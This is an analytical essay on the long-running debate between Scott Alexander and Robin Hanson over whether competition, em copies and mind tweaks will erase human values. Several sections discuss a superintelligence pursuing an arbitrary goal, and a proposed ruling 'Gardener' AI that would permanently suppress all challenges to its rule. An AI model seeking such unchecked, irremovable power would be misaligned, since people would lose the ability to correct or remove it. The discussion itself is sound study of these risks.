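# Scott Alexander and Robin Hanson on whether competition will erase what humans value

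## Hanson's forecast of copied minds, subsistence wages and changing values

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who first trained in physics. He blogs at Overcoming Bias and tries to forecast the far future using ordinary social science. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and essayist best known for the blog Slate Star Codex. Since 2014, they have argued intermittently about how competition will affect what humans value. Hanson expects competition to keep changing our descendants, including their values, and finds this mostly acceptable. Alexander fears it could eliminate leisure, love, art and perhaps consciousness.

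Alexander and Hanson have taken up the subject three times. The first exchange consists of two essays by Alexander, "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) and "The Goddess of Everything Else" (2015), and a reply in which Hanson defends competition. The second, in 2016, concerned Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book published that year about a future economy run by copied human minds. Alexander reviewed it at length on Slate Star Codex, and Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias in "Alexander on Age of Em". The third, in the 2020s, concerns AI as a possible successor to humanity, though the two don't always reply directly to each other.

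### The dream time

For most of history, most people lived near subsistence, with about enough to stay alive and replace themselves. In his 2009 Overcoming Bias essay *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson points out that income per person has risen lately only because the economy has grown faster than the population, and he argues that this cannot last.

One half of the argument is that physical limits must eventually slow economic growth almost to nothing. If income doubled only once a century, it would double 10,000 times in a million years, which multiplies it by about 10^3000, but the galaxy has only something like 10^70 atoms. The real economy doubles roughly every 15 years, so at that rate it would reach the limit far sooner.

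The other half is about population. People in rich nations now have few children, but some groups, such as Hutterites and Mormons, grow much faster than their neighbours. If such a group starts as a thousandth of the population and doubles every 25 years while everyone else holds steady, it will match all the others combined after 250 years. Today's economy can grow even faster than that. But once economic growth slows, any group that keeps doubling will outgrow the economy, and income per person will fall until it is near subsistence again.

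The argument depends on high fertility passing fairly reliably from parents to children, and on nobody stopping the process. In the essay, Hanson assumes the first condition will hold in some groups and states the second openly, saying that the forecast holds unless strong central controls prevent it. A reader commenting under the essay thought such controls likely, since whoever is in charge will restrict births where they start to cause trouble. Hanson addresses this point in the *Introduction* and opening chapters of the book. Selection requires only that groups vary and that some leave more descendants than others, so local limits favour whoever is best at evading them. Only forceful control over nearly all reproduction, everywhere, would end selection, and Hanson thinks humans will be unable to coordinate on that scale for a long time.

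Hanson calls the present era a "dream time", a phrase he borrows from Aboriginal Australian tradition, because unusual wealth lets people act in ways that do not help them compete. A false belief that might have starved a poor farmer does a rich person little harm, even over a lifetime. Hanson adds that humans evolved to show off more in good times, through art, charity, politics and conversation, and that we now live in one very long good time. Modern food, music, games and advertising also appeal to tastes that evolved when such things were rare. His main evidence that behaviour no longer serves its old function is the low birth rate of rich countries, where people have more resources than any of their ancestors but raise fewer children.

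Hanson calls a behaviour "maladaptive" if it leaves fewer descendants than some alternative would, and he says that adaptive behaviour may be bad for the world as a whole. His claim that the dream time will end is therefore a forecast, and doesn't imply that the change would be good. In the 2009 essay he says people will be "basically happy" afterwards, but gives no argument for this. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift* on Overcoming Bias, he conceded that he had given little thought to how hard and painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be. He did imagine, in the original essay, that distant descendants will tell stories about people of our time who foresaw the long adaptive ages, were horrified, and fought in vain to prevent them.

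### From one scanned brain to a world of copies

*The Age of Em* puts the end of the dream time much sooner, perhaps within a century. An em is a working software emulation of a particular human brain. To make one, technicians scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. If the model is good enough, it responds to the world much as the original person would. It has that person's memories, skills and temper, and people can talk to it and persuade it to take a job.

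The scenario rests on two assumptions. The first is that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it well, so they can make only a limited set of small edits to it. Hanson calls these edits mind tweaks, and they work somewhat like psychiatric drugs. The second is that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which makes em labour worth buying. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that he thought at the time that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The second assumption now looks weak, because AI built without any brain scan has advanced much faster than Hanson expected and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The book is now more useful as a worked example of what competition does to minds that owners can copy than as a guide to which technology comes next.

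An em needs no food and can live in great comfort in a virtual world, without hunger, dirt or physical pain. But someone must pay for the computer, energy, cooling and space it needs. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. The typical em in Hanson's forecast runs at about a thousand times human speed.

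Hanson's economic predictions follow from the ability to copy minds. In Alexander's example, a firm with a thousand openings for programmers must find a thousand people today, but in the em economy it can find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times.

Suppose the hardware for one em costs $10 an hour and firms pay em programmers $60. Another em with the same skills can copy itself, offer the copy at $50, and still clear $40 an hour. Someone else then offers $40. The undercutting stops only when the wage is close to $10, the em version of a subsistence wage, because a copy that earns less cannot pay for its hardware. This depends on competition between copies of different people. If all the good programmers were copies of one woman, they might agree to hold out for more. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of hardware costs once some 1,000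 humans have supplied scans that compete for jobs and engineers have found some 1,000 useful tweaks.

In Hanson's forecast, each worker's pay shrinks even as total wages take a larger share of world income. History seems to point the other way on pay. Average wages rose through two centuries of automation, as Barnett (2025) recalls in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, and most economists have concluded that automation creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys. But earlier machines took over particular tasks and left human workers scarce for the rest. An em can do every task its original could do, and factories can make more hardware to run ems as quickly as they make any other equipment, so labour stops being scarce.

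Copying also means the best workers are no longer scarce, so most wages go to copies of about a thousand people. Hanson calls all the copies of one human a "clan", and compares members of the leading clans to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. They tend to be workaholics, putting in perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it.

Biological humans cannot live on such pay. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that all of them must quickly retire, but that as a group they are rich and getting richer because they own investments in a booming economy. A person who owns nothing gets no share of the boom. The book describes humans as marginal to the em world. In a post on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that people who own most of the wealth are not marginal, whoever does the daily work, and that Hanson gives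 little reason to think they would lose control.

### Doubling in months

Growth speeds up because labour no longer limits it. Hanson estimates the new rate from manufacturing capacity and from history. Today's workshops and factories could produce their own mass in machines in roughly one to three months, and in an em economy the workers can multiply just as fast. Historically, by Hanson's figures, the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every 1,000, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Each change of era sped up growth by a factor of between 65 and 250. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks.

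Two past jumps are weak evidence for a law, and Hanson calls the resulting predictions fantastic and the regularities behind them poorly understood. The factory estimate is stronger, though it assumes that mining, power generation and construction can all keep pace.

None of this feels fast to an em, because an em running at a thousand times human speed experiences a calendar month as about 83 years. The whole era may last only a year or two of calendar time, which its inhabitants would experience as a millennium or two. Hanson does not claim to know what follows. Most of the growth consists of more ems, so it does not make ems richer.

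Alexander's Slate Star Codex review quotes Hanson's estimate that the book's analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming that they do. If the analysis is worthless wherever the assumptions fail, these figures suggest about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, though both figures are lower bounds and the calculation is rough. "Usefully informed" is also a modest standard for a book detailed enough to discuss how ems might swear.

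### A thousand workers who remember only holidays

Copies that Hanson calls "spurs" do much of the work in this economy. Each is made for a single task or working day, then ends or retires to a very slow speed. He expects ems to accept this calmly. An em making a spur would ask whether it wants to remember what the spur does, and would not think of the spur's end as a death.

Alexander describes an extreme case in which one em, the "trunk", is on holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes 1,000 copies of it, works them for 24 hours and then deletes them. At any moment, 1,000 of the em's 1,001 running versions, or 99.9%, are at work. Yet every worker starts its shift rested and cheerful, because it remembers only leisure.

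The trick is cheap because a thousand workers share the cost of one holiday. In another example from the review, an em could speed up a thousandfold and take a week off in ten minutes. That saves the employer time but hardly any money, since a faster em costs proportionally more to run.

Hanson's typical em has a less lopsided life than the trunk's copies. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they learn on the job disappears with them, so some ems have to carry their experience forward. Still, the example illustrates a pattern found throughout the book. Nearly all ems, if asked about their lives, would truthfully describe a great deal of leisure, even though nearly all the hours that ems live through are work. Hanson's summary that to most ems "it seems good to be an em" reflects what they would say about their lives, but a reader who gives more weight to the hours lived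 will also want to know how ems feel while they work.

### Foragers, farmers and the drift of values

Hanson expects ems to have different values from ours, and he bases this forecast on a theory about the past. Foragers, who lived by hunting and gathering, prized leisure, sharing, play and rough equality, and had norms against bragging and trying to dominate others. Farming required people to work longer at duller tasks, defend property, obey superiors and go to war, and farming societies used religion and pressure to conform to make all this seem right. Hanson calls the two outlooks forager and farmer values, and thinks forager values come more naturally to humans.

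Industry then made people rich, which weakened the threats that had enforced farmer discipline. On this account, the liberal drift of the last two centuries towards self-expression, tolerance, leisure and looser sexual rules is partly a return to forager ways. At work, however, people accept more ranking and more detailed orders than most farmers would have, because their incomes depend on it.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. Surveys find that poor nations put more weight on conformity, religion, hard work and authority, and rich ones on individualism, pleasure and trust, which is consistent with the theory. It fits individuals poorly, however. Caplan objects that income and conservatism have almost no correlation. Hanson had partly allowed for this, writing that wealth is not the main reason why particular people are liberal. The theory can still hold as a claim about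 whole societies, but there are rather few societies to test it on.

Applied to ems, the theory predicts that farmer values return as incomes fall to near subsistence and the old pressures come back. Ems are more religious, more often married and more devoted to work than people now. Part of this change happens without anyone changing their mind, because if a thousand people out of billions are the source of almost the whole em population, the em world largely has their values from the first day.

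Hanson knows that many readers will dislike the em future, and grants that those who reject it may be true to their core values. He advises them to look at the era in detail from the position of its typical residents before judging it, including what those residents enjoy, take pride in and would criticise in us. The advice rests on a comparison with our own past, since farmers would have found much of modern life shocking, yet few people today think this settles whether modern life is bad. Readers can follow the advice without treating the residents' opinion as final.

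The book describes a form of value drift, which is change in what people or their descendants care about from one generation to the next. Hanson sees why it frightens people. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that a mind can repair a damaged memory or a false belief through further experience, but a mind whose deep values have changed will not want the old ones back. He also thinks drift is normal and has no obvious limit. In the conversations that Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson's most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances, whatever those turn out to be, and he asks why they should not choose what they become, as we do.

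Hanson says that Alexander accepts nearly everything the book claims about what would happen if ems came first, but that they disagree about how likely this is and how much the resulting civilisation would be worth. The disagreement about worth runs through all three exchanges. If competition will keep changing what minds care about, should people now accept the results as their descendants' own business, or are some of the things they value worth defending even against descendants who would not miss them?

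## "Meditations on Moloch", "The Goddess of Everything Else" and Hanson's reply

In *Meditations on Moloch*, posted on 30 July 2014, Alexander argued that competition can destroy things that every competitor values. He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem about Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice. Alexander uses the god as a symbol of multipolar traps, in which many competitors each gain by giving something up, but all end up worse off and none can stop alone.

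One of his fourteen examples, which he first used in an essay on libertarianism, is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so pollution cancels the whole profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each makes $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste, and makes $999 while his neighbours make $699. All the farmers can see that $700 is better than nothing, but each still gains by switching his filter off.

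Nobody on the lake changes what they care about, so an enforceable contract would solve their problem. In another of Alexander's examples, a population stops wanting a better outcome. His fears about the far future are mostly about that kind of trap.

### The rats that gave up art

A few rats land on an island full of food, where they have time to make great art. Each has a dozen children, and within a couple of generations there are ten thousand rats, as many as the island can feed. From then on, some of every generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it goes extinct. Rats that limit their litters or try to conserve the island's nuts are outcompeted in the same way.

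A calculation with made-up numbers, not from Alexander's essay, shows roughly how fast the artists could decline. Suppose 99% of the rats are artists, and artists leave 1% fewer surviving offspring than non-artists. The ratio of artists to non-artists starts at 99 to 1 and is multiplied by 0.99 each generation. For artists to fall to 1% of the population, that ratio must shrink by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. This takes ln(9,801) / −ln(0.99), or about 914, generations. If artists leave 10% fewer survivors, it takes about 87 generations.

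At 25 years per generation, humans would take nearly 23,000 years to go through 914 generations, while minds that could copy themselves once a day would take two and a half years.

The calculation assumes that offspring inherit the taste for art, that its drawbacks stay constant, and that it brings no competitive advantage. Inheritance can fail even when a group has very large families. Alexander discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. They calculate that if they start at 2% of the population and have eight children per couple while everyone else has two, they will make up half the population within three generations. But by their own account, 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull children left at that rate, each couple would add only 1.6 members to the next generation, and the movement would shrink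 unless it found converts.

There is also reason to doubt that art is useless in competition. Humans have painted for more than 30,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they lived close to subsistence. If the taste for art were heritable and carried a steady net fitness disadvantage of 1%, it should have almost vanished by now. More likely, art helped people survive and reproduce enough to offset its disadvantages, or the taste for it came with other abilities that did.

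Hanson had already suggested how music might help people compete. In "What Function Music?", a 2012 post that Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Motives*, he argues that people who enjoy the same music come to share attitudes, which shows loyalty to their group. This works because listeners have little direct control over their moods, and anyone who could choose what to feel could fake the loyalty. If Hanson is right, music is safer from competition than the rats' art was, at least until people can edit minds well enough to fake an emotional response.

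### What holds the process back

Alexander knows that life has often improved, and he names four things that have kept competition from destroying everything else. He thinks technology will weaken all of them.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have plenty to eat until they and their rivals multiply enough to finish it. Alexander thinks humanity is in such a period now, and he borrows Hanson's term "dream time" for it. It ends once people can create new minds as fast as they can build hardware.

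Physical limits also restrain cruelty. A slave owner who denies his slaves food and sleep soon gets less work out of them. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who held that ancient masters often paid their slaves wages and let them buy their freedom, because skilled work is hard to supervise or to force with a whip. But stimulants reduce the need for sleep, tracking devices make escape harder, and a robot needs neither rest nor good treatment. Human reproduction is also slow, since each child takes nine months of pregnancy and many years of care, but copying minds would remove that limit.

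Some competition serves people's wants. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to satisfy American customers and offer conditions good enough to attract Ethiopian workers. But this protection for customers and workers is fragile. It fails if the grower finds a toxic pesticide that customers don't know about, or if five workers apply for every job. If a robot picks the coffee more cheaply, the grower no longer needs the workers, and people without wages have little influence as customers either. Alexander sees a similar weakness in democracy, where politicians compete for votes and will drop a good policy if it would lose them an election.

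The remaining safeguard is coordination, since governments, schools, guilds and circles of friends can make rules and punish those who break them. The internet makes it easier to organise, but Alexander argues that coordination works only while the people doing it hold most of the force, and a superintelligent machine would hold more than everyone else together. A country cannot opt out alone, because even if it bans dangerous technologies and protects its culture, it still has to survive foreign armies, goods and ideas.

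Alexander expects one of two endings unless some extraordinary effort prevents them. A superintelligence might pursue an arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, and destroy everything else. Or Hanson's ems might edit themselves to compete until they no longer want art, science, philosophy or love. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he adds that consciousness could disappear too, leaving a rich and complicated economy with nobody in it to benefit.

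Alexander's remedy is a "Gardener", a superintelligence that shares human values and rules everywhere. He draws on Bostrom's idea that a machine able to design better machines could improve so quickly that no rival could catch up. It could then permanently suppress competition, including any challenge to its own rule.

Earlier in the essay, Alexander had considered human monarchs as rulers who stand outside the contest and so can act for everyone, but conceded that the monarch might be a Stalin. Readers objected that no monarch stands outside the contest, because even a dictator has to keep generals and officials on his side. An AI that ran its own army and civil service would not depend on such people. It would be better placed than any king to end multipolar traps, but if its values were wrong, nobody could remove it.

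### Selection as a source of cooperation

Alexander gave competition more credit a year later, in his fable *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015). The Goddess of Cancer creates life and orders it to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. The Goddess of Everything Else cannot cancel the order, so she shows living things that they can obey it better by working together. Cells that join into bodies fly to new islands and outnumber the cells still in the swamp. Animals form packs and hives. Chieftains who pursue peace and art end up with larger empires and fuller treasuries. At each stage the Goddess of Cancer strikes back with tumours, cheating or war, but most of the cooperation survives. By the end, humans no longer have the natures the Goddess of Cancer gave them, and they leave Earth to live in contentment among the stars.

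The biology behind this is selection at more than one level. A cheat can do better than its neighbours while groups full of cheats do worse than other groups. For example, one group of 100 might have 90 cooperators and 10 cheats, and another might have 10 cooperators and 90 cheats. In the first group, each cooperator leaves 1.9 descendants on average and each cheat leaves 2.2. In the second, the figures are 0.9 and 1.1. The cooperators' share falls within both groups, from 90% to about 89% and from 10% to about 8%. But their total across both groups rises from 100 to 180, while the cheats' total rises from 100 to 121, so the cooperators' overall share grows from 50% to about 60%.

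The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how selection can favour the behaviour that the rats lost. The gain lasts only if new groups keep forming and cooperative groups keep displacing the others, because cheats still become more common within each group.

The fable therefore qualifies the 2014 essay a good deal by having competition also produce eyes, friendship and cathedrals. The essay had presented cancer as one of the traps, and competition as mostly using up whatever people valued.

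"The Goddess of Everything Else" does much less to show that the process ends well. In every earlier stage, the cooperators won because they left more descendants. The people at the end have lost the drive to multiply, so a minority who kept it could outgrow them, just as the hungrier rats outgrew the artists in "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander deals with this in half a line by having "omnibenevolent angels" rule over everyone, so the fable still relies on a Gardener. It also differs here from Hanson, who sees no stage at which our descendants escape selection.

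### Hanson's defence of competition

In the early 2020s the philosopher Agnes Callard asked Hanson to comment on "Meditations on Moloch". He replied on Overcoming Bias with "Earth: A Status Report", which doesn't mention the fable. Hanson's main reaction to the human situation is gratitude that he is alive and intelligent in a mostly dead universe, lives in an unusually rich era, and often gets what he wants.

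Hanson takes Moloch to mean competition in general, or at least the bad sort, and calls the essay a "primal scream" with no proof behind it. A few days later he added a note saying that many readers had told him Alexander meant only that "bad equilibria are bad". Hanson thought this expressed a mood well but did nothing to support building an AI god. The readers' interpretation fits the fish farms and many of the other examples. But the rats illustrate a stronger claim, that selection can remove the values themselves, and this is the claim that leads Alexander to want a Gardener.

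Hanson counters that competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, and animals with brains for at least half a billion. He thinks those animals had lives worth living on average, as did the roughly hundred billion humans who have lived. His claim about humans is more persuasive than his claim about animals, which he doesn't argue for and which isn't obviously true, since in many species most of the young die soon after birth.

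The good record counts against part of Alexander's account. He credits excess resources with letting art and love flourish, but foragers and farmers had both while living near subsistence. The physical limits, however, held throughout those four billion years, when nothing could copy an adult mind or remove one desire from it and keep the rest. The record is therefore good evidence about competition among creatures with bodies like ours, but weak evidence about the limit Alexander fears, where the competitors are minds that anyone can copy and edit.

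According to the summary in *Moloch and multi-level selection*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also argues in his essay "Moloch Hasn't Won" that things are pretty good and that luck doesn't explain it. In his view, perfect competition does not exist, and no strategy stays best for long in a changing, uncertain world.

That last point means the rats' art could survive if it helped in some years and hurt in others. Imperfect competition by itself only delays the loss. With a steady disadvantage of 0.1%, artists still fall from 99% to 1% of the population, though it takes about 9,200 generations.

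### Whether to build a guardian

Hanson grants that if people could easily and reliably create a god to run a utopia, perhaps they should. But he objects to the gamble of fixing one AI's goals in advance, setting off a sudden, enormous growth in its power, and having to accept whatever results. He finds it as easy to fear that such an AI would end life or conscious experience as to fear that competition would.

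Hanson also expects trouble from any single global system, even one that starts well. It might rot (gradually stop working well), destroy itself, or forbid expansion to distant places that would be hard to control. In his view, competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust cure for rot and self-destruction.

The two-group example gives this some support, since cooperation there lasts only while groups have rivals, and a world ruler has none. But Hanson gives no reason specific to AI to expect rot. A machine that could inspect and repair its own code might not decay as firms and empires do.

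A simple comparison, again not from either writer, shows what they disagree about. Let v be the value of a future left to competition, as a fraction of the value of one under a working guardian. Let p be the chance that an attempt to create a guardian works, and suppose that a failed attempt leaves nothing of value. The attempt is then worth making only if p is greater than v. An attempt with a 5% chance of success is a good bet if competition would preserve 1% of what matters, but a terrible one if it would preserve half.

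In his essay, Alexander puts v close to zero. Hanson says he too might take the gamble if he were quite sure that every alternative led to almost nothing, but that this isn't remotely our situation. The gamble would be even worse if a failed guardian caused great suffering.

Hanson recommends innovation for ordinary bad equilibria. People have usually thought of plausible solutions already, but they need to test them on a small scale so that successes persuade others to join. On the fish lake, a single farm that tests a filter just loses $299 a month, but a small lake that tests an enforceable contract could find that it works, and bigger lakes could copy it. The method suits problems that a group can solve for itself. It helps less with the rats' problem, where a group that shows restraint is outcompeted by everyone who doesn't, however well its members live in the meantime.

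### Which values have to last

Hanson expects Alexander to answer that creatures have kept getting what they value only because their values changed along with their worlds, whereas Alexander wants descendants who succeed without changing their values. Hanson asks which values Alexander means. If he means very concrete ones, preserving them would mean that nobody could ever change their taste in music, films or clothes. At the other extreme is the wish to reproduce, which competition will preserve without help. Alexander must mean some level in between, but Hanson complains that Alexander never says which, or why others should care about that level as much as he does.

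Hanson uses music to illustrate the "modest" value drift he accepts. Suppose our descendants get so used to communicating by text that most of them stop talking aloud and lose interest in music. They still enjoy art in text and other forms, and a minority who still pay attention to sound keep music going. Hanson does not find this terrible, and certainly not bad enough to justify risking everything on an AI god to prevent it. He says he has some preferences about what his descendants will value, but doesn't feel greatly at risk within the range of futures he thinks plausible.

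Alexander had given a partial answer in 2014. He feared losing art, science, love, philosophy and consciousness, and a world that replaced songs with some art made of text would still have all five. So he could accept Hanson's example and keep his fear, but he would still need to explain why he fears losing these five things and can accept losing songs. Consciousness is the easiest to justify, because without it nobody could enjoy the other four.

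Hanson defends modest value drift with the case of people who lose interest in music, but the descendants he predicts could lose interest in everything on Alexander's list. He predicts that, relatively soon on evolutionary timescales, continued competition will produce descendants who value reproduction directly and in the abstract, and whose values need never change again. They might keep friendship, or art made of text, for as long as these helped them to multiply. If either stopped helping, they would have no reason to keep it, and dropping it would not count as value drift.

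## The 2016 review of "The Age of Em" and Hanson's answer

Hanson asks readers to consider the em era as its residents see it before condemning it. In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander replies that he is infuriated by the habit of noticing that our ancestors would have hated racial equality and secularism, deciding that they were wrong, and then approving in advance of whatever values come next. He thinks people can do this only because they imagine future values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science fiction story about a pleasant future of starships and plenty in which rape was legal and opposing it counted as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. But Alexander argues that the question of how much to fear value drift only arises for future values that really violate ours.

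Alexander credits Hanson with describing such a future, but is less sure that Hanson deserves credit for not being upset by it. The em world has little crime, enough food and full employment, but so does Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

Alexander then concedes that our ancestors would have looked at us with horror, and that a utilitarian would struggle to object to ems who happily work 18 hours a day because employers copied people who like doing so. He still wants to be able to defend his own values no matter what, because they are his, even though they may be provincial and arbitrary.

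Hanson later asked, about "Meditations on Moloch", why anyone else should care about Alexander's favourite values as much as he does. On this view, nobody else has to. The drawback is that a work-loving em could say the same about its own values, and so could a farmer attached to rank and obedience. But the view still answers the argument from our ancestors. If farmers who hated modern life were making a mistake, someone has to say what the mistake was and show that we are repeating it. If they were only being loyal to what they cared about, we can be loyal to what we care about too.

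Hanson does not really deny this. In the chapter summaries for the book, he compares his readers to parents, who may disown children whose values they can't accept.

### The battery company

Alexander's larger worry is that people could drop out of the economy altogether. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants technology to improve human life, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the customer is a mother driving her child to soccer practice. Then a design algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a program that runs businesses replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits. Later, banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the shareholders, and trucks carrying raw materials replace the mother.

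If every company does the same, the economy can go on building mines, factories and even spaceships with no humans as workers, owners or customers. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy. He takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Land. As Alexander reads him, Land welcomes it.

Alexander places the em economy partway between today's world and the Ascended Economy. Ems have already lost biological bodies and ordinary parenthood. Further along, he sees ems with no leisure, and then ems who think only about their work. He can hardly tell that last stage apart from the Ascended Economy.

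Many readers doubted that an economy could lose its human customers. Alexander largely agreed with them in *Ascended Economy?*, a follow-up post on Slate Star Codex. The first companies have to sell to humans, and later ones can sell to other companies, so every chain of customers should end with a person, as should every chain of owners. Humans would drop out only by accident. For example, a steel company that takes mining robots as payment and a robot company that takes steel could keep trading with each other even if no one else wanted either product.

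Small errors might also build up along a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a human customer, and each serves 99% of the purpose of the layer it sells to. The layer farthest from the customer would then serve only about 37% of the customer's purpose.

The concession matters because profit explains only the first half of the battery story. A company gains by replacing a worker with a cheaper robot, but not by losing its customers, and owners have no reason to replace themselves. Alexander adds that he doesn't expect this future, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably transform the world before anyone built an economy around it.

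Hanson's scenario, however, includes another way for an economy to become pointless in Alexander's sense. Ems earn and spend, so the em economy serves both them and biological humans, whose share of total wealth Hanson expects to fall. It would become pointless if the ems stopped wanting anything but work.

### Three edits to a mind

Alexander thinks mind tweaks could do this. He begins with one that Hanson himself proposes. Ems reproduce by copying, and sex takes time and attention, so ems may suppress their sexuality, perhaps with a switch to turn it back on. Hanson thinks some demand for sex and romance will probably persist. Alexander expects the change about ten minutes into the em era. As a psychiatrist, he knows that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already suppresses sexuality.

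Stimulants worry Alexander more. Drugs such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they can be addictive and bad for the body. An em has no body to harm, and its employer can restore it from a backup if its mind goes wrong. A simulated drug can also act on only the brain regions that matter for concentration. Alexander sees no reason why an employer would switch it off. If an em lawyer started to wonder about philosophy while drafting a contract, the employer would increase the dose.

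The last edit is wireheading, which stimulates a mind's reward system directly instead of through the things that normally cause reward. Alexander says questions about leisure stop mattering if ems control their own reward systems. He considers it worse than slavery if employers control those systems, because a slave can at least wish to be elsewhere. Together with the stimulants, wireheading could produce workers who never think, or want to think, about anything except their task.

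Hanson expects little slavery among ems, partly because wages near subsistence leave an owner hardly any profit. Caplan, who argued with him about this on Econlib, thinks terror works even on skilled workers if they cannot quit, and cites the Soviet scientists who built nuclear weapons under Stalin. Hanson answers that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. His answer does not cover control over rewards, which makes workers eager, as Hanson says they must be to do creative work.

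Alexander moves quickly here between claims that need separate evidence. An em could lose its leisure and still long for it, as many overworked people do now. Losing every wish except the wish to work is a much bigger change, and such an em would miss nothing. The claim that the em's consciousness no longer does anything, or that the em is not conscious at all, goes further still.

### Do breaks and daydreams pay?

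Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in "Alexander on Age of Em". He thinks Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Our habits and mental abilities evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense for employers to repair and reuse them than to throw most of them out. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who focus only on their task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics, and love and sex support relationships.

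Hanson also finds it odd to hear this complaint from Alexander, who works full time as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays. He says there would be demand in the em economy for many copies of Alexander, "pretty much just as he is". Hanson argues that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so we should be able to value ems who work as hard.

This is a good answer to the complaint about lost leisure. It is a weaker answer to the concern about ems that can't want anything else, since today's workaholics can still fall in love or change careers. Office politics is also a doubtful example. A worker who is good at it may win a promotion over a colleague without benefiting the employer, and in the em economy employers decide which minds to copy.

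Hanson's figures can be used to check his claim about breaks. According to the book, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute, and rest restores about 1% a minute. After an hour of work, an em performs 6% worse and needs six minutes of rest to recover. Its average performance over the hour is 97%, so the employer pays for 66 minutes of hardware and gets the equivalent of 58.2 minutes of fresh work, or 88%.

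If the employer instead deletes the tired copy after an hour and starts a rested one, it gets 97%. That is 10% more work for the same money, assuming that starting a copy costs almost nothing. When wages are close to the cost of hardware, 10% is a large advantage. Hanson draws much the same conclusion in the book, where he expects many tasks and many of the short-lived spurs to last about an hour.

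Sleep takes more time than breaks, and copying removes the need for it too. Alexander describes an em surgeon whose operations do not depend on what happened the day before. She sleeps for one night, and her employer saves a copy of her in the morning. Whenever the working copy gets tired, it finishes its operation, and the employer deletes it and starts the saved one, so she never has to sleep again. If an ordinary em's 12-hour working day includes its breaks, each hour of its actual work costs about 2.2 times as much as an hour from a copy that works the whole time it exists. This is consistent with Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three.

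So the numbers support Alexander's view on leisure. A thousand copies can share the memory of one break, even if breaks are a deeply rooted part of productive work, as Hanson says. But the same numbers support Hanson's view that ems would keep their other wishes, because an employer who can start each hour with a rested, curious and sociable mind has less reason to edit it. The main exception is work that builds on experience, for which ems would still need real rest or a tweak that replaced it.

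Whether a tweak could replace rest depends partly on what causes fatigue. Hanson says the gains from breaks don't seem to depend much on motivation. PsyPost's *Mental fatigue has psychological triggers* describes three experiments that suggest otherwise. People with specific, difficult goals felt more motivated and reported feeling less drained by mental work. If some fatigue depends on motivation, an employer who controls rewards could reduce it. But the evidence is self-reported, and the article still recommends short breaks.

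### How soon, and how far

Hanson's other defence is that brains are hard to redesign. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (2016) imagines giving an engineer dozens of old financial programs in machine code, without the source code, and asking for a clean general-purpose version. He thinks brains would be at least as hard to untangle. Rafal Smigrodzki argues that brains have separable parts, since a few hundred electrodes and some software can already bypass several brain regions and move a limb. Hanson replies that one example doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software.

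But an employer could change what an em wants without redesigning its brain. Psychiatric drugs alter sexual desire and concentration, although nobody fully understands how the brain produces either. Hanson partly accepts this in his chapter summaries. He thinks complexity makes ems unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, but that their inclinations towards art, sex or parenting are more likely to weaken. An em that could still love or paint but rarely wanted to would be close to what Alexander fears.

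One success would also spread quickly. A reader commenting under Hanson's reply pointed out that a company would gladly use an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power, and that its copies could then take over an industry. Alexander expects brain research to speed up, because scientists could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of one person and reload any that died.

Hanson limits his claim to the "early em era", in which he can't see "thoughtless workers" being the most productive, and says he is offering no long-term assurances. Alexander disagrees with him about the early era, most plainly when he predicts that sexual desire would last ten minutes. They are much closer about the endpoint, because Hanson grants that it is reasonable to worry about what we will lose. The early era would be short for anyone outside it, though a typical em would have a millennium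 or two to find better tweaks.

### Would anyone be there?

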